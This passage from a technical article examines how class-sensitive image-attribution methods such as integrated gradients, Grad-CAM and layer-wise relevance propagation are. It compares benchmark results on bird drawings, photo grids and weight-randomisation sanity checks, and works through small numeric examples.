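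*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses a common scaling, in which the lowest value of each map becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This scaling can create or hide differences between the maps of two classes. For example, the maps $(3, -1, 0)$ and $(1, -3, 0)$ become $(1, 0, 0.25)$ and $(1, 0, 0.75)$. The third pixel matters to neither class, yet after scaling it looks three times as important for the second. The scaling preserves the order of the pixels within a map, so it does not affect tests that use only this order.

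### Why Grad-CAM loses its lead

In the patch experiment, Grad-CAM separated the classes much better than integrated gradients did. On the birds, the two methods were level on VGG16, and integrated gradients was ahead by 0.20 on ResNet-50 and by 0.43 on ViT-B/16.

Low resolution is part of the reason. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, note that the late layers used by methods like Grad-CAM typically have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image. In a 7 by 7 map, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, enough to include both a beak and an eye. If the beak belongs to A and the eye to B, the map can hardly separate them. Hesse and colleagues also suspect that coarse maps miss relevant parts because the parts are small. The generated patches were larger targets on an otherwise empty background, which suited Grad-CAM better.

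The results for the two convolutional networks fit this explanation, since the last convolutional layer usually has 14 by 14 cells in VGG16 and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50. But ViT-B/16 also divides a standard image into 14 by 14 patches, and Grad-CAM does no better than random maps on that model. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, offer the reason that Grad-CAM assumes the network averages its feature maps over all positions and computes the logits linearly from these averages. The original vision transformer instead collects information in a separate "class token" through attention. Integrated gradients makes no assumption about the layers, which may be why its score hardly changes between VGG16 and the transformer.

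### Grids of photographs

The birds are simple drawings, and a method might behave differently on photographs. Another test arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and explains one class at a time. The map for each class should mark the photograph of that class. The grid avoids the need to find one natural scene with two suitable classes.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) reports results for integrated gradients on four vision transformers of the same size that were trained in different ways. The paper says its version of the test records whether the strongest attribution falls in the right region. If a map ignored the class, its strongest attribution would fall in the right photograph 25 per cent of the time in a grid of four and 11 per cent in a grid of nine. The table gives the scores in per cent.

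| Method | ViT | DeiT | DeiT III | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer LRP | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

LeGrad, AttnLRP, Chefer LRP and DAVE are all designed for transformers. Wróbel and colleagues proposed DAVE themselves, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. Still, the three methods tested on transformers in both their study and FunnyBirds ranked the same in each, with Chefer LRP first, integrated gradients second and input × gradient third.

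The gap between the first two is much larger here, at 13 to 21 percentage points, partly because the grid test makes a different comparison. The bird test compares the same part in two maps, so evidence shared by both classes cancels, whereas the grid test compares different regions within one map, so shared evidence remains. In the maps $(3, 1, 100)$ and $(1, 3, 100)$, for example, the third variable always has the strongest attribution, so a method that passes every comparison in the bird test could fail every one in the grid test. The grid test also uses only the strongest location, so its result depends on a few extreme pixels, which puts grainy maps at a disadvantage.

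A black baseline can lower the score in both tests. If a black part of a bird gets zero in both maps, the tie counts as an error. In a grid, a dark photograph may receive less attribution than its brighter neighbours.

Multiplying by the pixel values cannot explain the gap between integrated gradients and DAVE, because both methods do it. Smoothing alone does not explain it either. DAVE averages over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies and scores below integrated gradients on all four networks.

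The two methods also handle attention differently. An attention layer forms weighted averages of the information in the patches, and the weights depend on the patches. DAVE treats the weights as fixed when it calculates the contribution of the information that passes through, whereas integrated gradients also includes the patches' effect on the weights.

Suppose the score for a class is $xy$, where $x$ is the evidence in the photograph of that class and $y$ is a feature in a neighbouring photograph that scales the evidence's contribution. If both are 1 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each. A method that treats $y$ as a fixed weight attributes 1 to $x$ and 0 to $y$. The grid test gives the second method a higher score, but integrated gradients does not misdescribe the network by crediting the neighbouring photograph, since removing $y$ would reduce the class score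 to 0.

It is unclear how often a trained transformer uses neighbouring photographs in the grid. The photographs' labels don't show whether it does, so one would have to replace the neighbouring photographs and measure the change in the score. Hesse and colleagues also object that a grid looks unlike the images on which the network was trained.

The network affects the score at least as much as the path does. Wróbel and colleagues also test two B-cos transformers, whose layers are built so that their weights align with the relevant input. Integrated gradients scores about 58 per cent on both, which is 18 to 26 points higher than on the conventional transformers. On each of the six networks, it scores only 2 to 7 points higher than input × gradient. The choice of method still makes a large difference, since the explanation built into the B-cos networks scores 79.7 and 87.7 per cent.

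### Benchmarks that never change the class

Most large recent benchmarks provide little information about class sensitivity. Nishankar and colleagues compare 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. They measure how well the maps predict changes in the output and locate objects, and how stable, concise and quick to compute the maps are. None of these measures compares the maps of two classes. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applies 20 measures to 17 methods, also without comparing classes.

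A method can do well on such measures even if it ignores the class. Attention rollout, for instance, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Its formula doesn't include the class, so every class gets the same map. Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless find that it produces consistently stable explanations. Domeniconi and colleagues give an even simpler example using Average Drop, a popular measure that multiplies the image by the map and records how far the class score falls. A map with the value 1 at every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it gets the best possible score for any class.

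A method can locate objects well and still separate classes poorly. Besides testing methods on grids, Wróbel and colleagues measure how much of the attribution for an ordinary photograph lies inside a box around the object. With the DINO network, this share is 82.3 per cent for LeGrad and 72.2 per cent for integrated gradients. But on grids with the same network, LeGrad scores 29.0 per cent, the lowest of the seven methods and 8 points below integrated gradients.

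The general measures also disagree with each other about integrated gradients. Klein and colleagues tested whether measures of faithfulness, which are meant to show how well a map reflects the network's behaviour, ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. The measures did so for integrated gradients in only a third of the combinations of network and image dataset, but in all of them for expected gradients, which averages over many baselines. The rank of integrated gradients may therefore depend heavily on which measure a benchmark uses.

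Domeniconi and colleagues run FunnyBirds with integrated gradients on four networks, including Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. But they combine target sensitivity with the completeness and part-ranking scores, and report only how the combined score correlates with other measures. This doesn't show whether the high target-sensitivity scores from 2023 extend to these networks. They may not extend to transformers, since Nishankar and colleagues find that rankings from convolutional networks often fail to carry over to them.

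### Changing the weights instead of the class

A better-known test randomises the network's weights and checks whether the maps change. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) credits this "sanity check" to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). A test of class sensitivity instead keeps the network fixed and changes the class being explained.

A method can pass either test and fail the other. If a program explained the sum of all the logits, whichever class the user asked about, its maps would depend on the weights but not on the class. If it displayed a stored picture for each class, its maps would differ between classes but stay the same when the weights changed.

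The two tests come close to each other when one randomises only the last layer. In many classifiers, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of features $h_j$ from the layer before, plus a constant. By linearity,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{k}(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathrm{IG}_i^{h_j}(x),$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for class $k$. All the classes use the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. Explaining another class replaces one set of trained weights with another, while randomising the last layer replaces it with a random set.

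Trained weights for two classes may be similar. If three features have maps that don't overlap, the weights $(3, 1, 5)$ and $(1, 3, 5)$ produce maps with the same strongest feature, but random weights such as $(-2, 4, -1)$ produce a very different map. So a large change after randomising the weights doesn't guarantee a large difference between the maps for two real classes.

Sixt and colleagues applied the weight test to methods that pass relevance backward using modified rules instead of the gradient. Guided backpropagation, most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and several related methods produced maps that depended little on the later layers. In one example, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16.

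A theorem in the paper explains why this happens for rules that pass on only positive relevance. In an example with two features per layer, each feature passes two thirds of its relevance to the corresponding feature in the layer below and one third to the other. Class A starts with $(1, 0)$ and class B with $(0, 1)$. After one layer, the relevance is $(0.67, 0.33)$ for A and $(0.33, 0.67)$ for B. After five layers, it is $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the classes are practically indistinguishable. The theorem is that a long product of matrices without negative entries generally converges to a matrix that sends every starting vector in the same direction, so choosing another class can change only the strength of the map.

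The gradient passes through negative weights as well as positive ones, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. Sixt and colleagues state that the convergence doesn't affect methods based directly on the gradient, including integrated gradients. That rules out one cause of identical class maps, but it isn't enough to make a method strongly class-sensitive. DeepLIFT also avoids the convergence, because its rules let positive and negative relevance mix. Yet DeepSHAP, which uses similar rules, gave a null patch about as much attribution as the right patch in Khakzar and colleagues' experiment.

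Researchers disagree about what a failed weight test means. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method which ignores the last layer can't faithfully explain the prediction, since that layer is responsible for it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps produced by altered backward rules represent the input information the network uses in its decision, and should not be read as scores for the inputs. Such a map might still be useful for seeing what information reaches the decision, but it does little to explain why the network preferred one class to another.

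The result of a weight test on integrated gradients can also depend on how the maps are displayed. With absolute values and a black baseline, the shared factor can keep the photograph's outlines visible after the weights are randomised, just as it can make the maps of two classes look alike.
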